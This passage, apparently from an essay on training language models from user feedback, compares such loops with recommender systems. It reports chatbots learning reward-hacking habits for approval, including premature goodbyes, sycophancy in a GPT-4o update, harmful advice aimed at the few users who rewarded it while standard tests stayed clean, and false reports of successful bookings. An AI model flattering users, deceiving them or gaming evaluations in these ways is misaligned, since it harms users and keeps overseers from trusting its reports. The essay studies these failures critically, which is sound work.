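People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye early. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

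This loop was slow. Training took a day or two and used a fixed prediction model, so the chatbot couldn't learn from responses to its new farewells. A faster loop might have discouraged the most pointless ones. But hearts from real users rose by 28% overall, so fresh feedback would still have favoured the version that scored worst on helpfulness. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and most of the people who found the chatbot less useful had no way to show it through hearts.

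The hardest faults to detect may be those that affect few people. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues where only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them. Exploiting 2% of users can raise the overall approval rate by at most 2 percentage points, so monitoring the average would show a small improvement. The model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

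Filtering the data only partly helped. Before training, Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful. In the booking example, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Mixing in standard safety data didn't reduce the harmful advice much, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the tests.

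### A slow update with the same weakness

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that updating a model slowly isn't enough to prevent such problems. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and the last made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

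OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed.

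OpenAI had time to test the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. The A/B test had the same weakness as the training, because both relied on what users liked at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

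The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The episode partly supports the argument that users expose faults, since wide use revealed within two days what the tests had missed. But staff had to interpret that evidence and overrule the approval ratings. A system that automatically trained on those ratings would have reinforced the flattery, and a loop as fast as Composer's could have released nine more versions in those two days.

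If the change had been spread over many small updates, it might have gone unnoticed, as with slow drift in a recommender, because each update could pass a comparison with the one before it. Also comparing each update with a version from a month earlier would make the total change visible.

### Where recommender evidence carries over

A recommender chooses among items that other people have made, while a language model can produce almost anything. For example, training produced broken tool calls and premature goodbyes because they scored well. A language model can also lie about what it has done, as in the booking example, whereas a film recommender can't mislead viewers about whether they watched a film. In this respect, recommender studies are likely to understate the risk of reward hacking in language models.

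People bring many of their own tasks to a language model, so self-reinforcement in the choice of training examples should be weaker than in a feed, at least for practical work. A programmer asks Composer to fix a bug because the software has one, regardless of how Composer behaved yesterday. Such tasks act like the outside data that weaken a loop in performative prediction. They offer less protection when conversation is itself the purpose. In Meta's test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a reply can easily shape what the person says next.

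Recommenders and language models also store what they learn differently. The fastest updates to many recommenders change only embeddings. Composer has no user embeddings, and each cycle adjusts all its weights. It does this every few hours, whereas Monolith updates its dense weights once a day. Evidence that frequent embedding updates are safe is therefore only weak evidence that Composer's updates are safe. One person's feedback has almost no effect on a model trained on billions of tokens, so a feedback loop that narrows one user's tastes is less likely. But a fault that many people reward can spread to everyone, including people working on unrelated tasks.

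A model that shares one set of weights across all users can still treat them differently based on what it reads about them, as the 2% experiment showed. OpenAI reports that stored memories of past conversations worsened sycophancy in some cases. Training separate weights for each user would probably be riskier still, as Williams and colleagues note. Kongsilp's shopping test suggests why. Each model served one simulated user and learned from at most six attempts on its first night. Of the 20 models with a separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended near zero. Jackson and colleagues are considering versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would fall between one model per user and one model for everyone.

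Feedback to a language model can be much more informative than a click. A swipe shows that someone didn't want a video, but not what they wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system, used by developers at Tencent Cloud, that learns from the code people finally keep. The system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the person has moved on, and treats whatever is now between those two passages as the suggestion it should have made. A second language model trims this to the length of a useful suggestion. The share of suggestions people accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

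Even when a user rejects a suggestion, Echo gets an example of a better answer, which removes much of the algorithmic confounding that affects clicks. Some remains, because if someone accepts a suggestion without noticing a bug in it, the bug becomes part of the next training target.

Written replies can also show what the model should have answered. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows a model the user's follow-up message, works out how the model would have answered had it seen that message first, and trains it towards that answer. Training on real conversations this way improved the model's ability to follow instructions without harming its other skills. When people can judge the result, richer feedback makes a language model's feedback loop easier to correct than a recommendation feed's. It also adds steps that training can exploit, because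 software has to decide whether a reply is a complaint and whether an edit was kept.

Some recommenders deliver new weights within seconds, while each update to Tab and Composer takes hours. Few coding habits or conversational preferences change as quickly as the supply of new videos, so cutting a language model's lag from hours to minutes would probably help less than the same cut does for a short-video recommender. Cursor expects its feedback to slow down as Composer takes on longer tasks and people check its work only every few hours.

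An exploit's growth, however, can depend on the number of updates rather than the hours elapsed. If an exploit needs ten updates to become common, engineers have about two days to notice it at Composer's pace and less than a day at Tab's. Lag alone is a poor guide to this risk, because a developer can take many training steps without new feedback. Meta trained its chatbot for about 10,000 steps against a fixed model that predicted what users would like.

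None of these language-model studies varies only the update interval. Cursor could do so with the kind of test described for recommenders, updating one copy of Composer every five hours and another once a day. Both copies would need the same amount of data and the same learning rate, so the daily copy would take fewer but larger steps. Expert reviewers could then check a random sample of each copy's work for faults that users had missed or rewarded, such as hidden security flaws and false reports of success.
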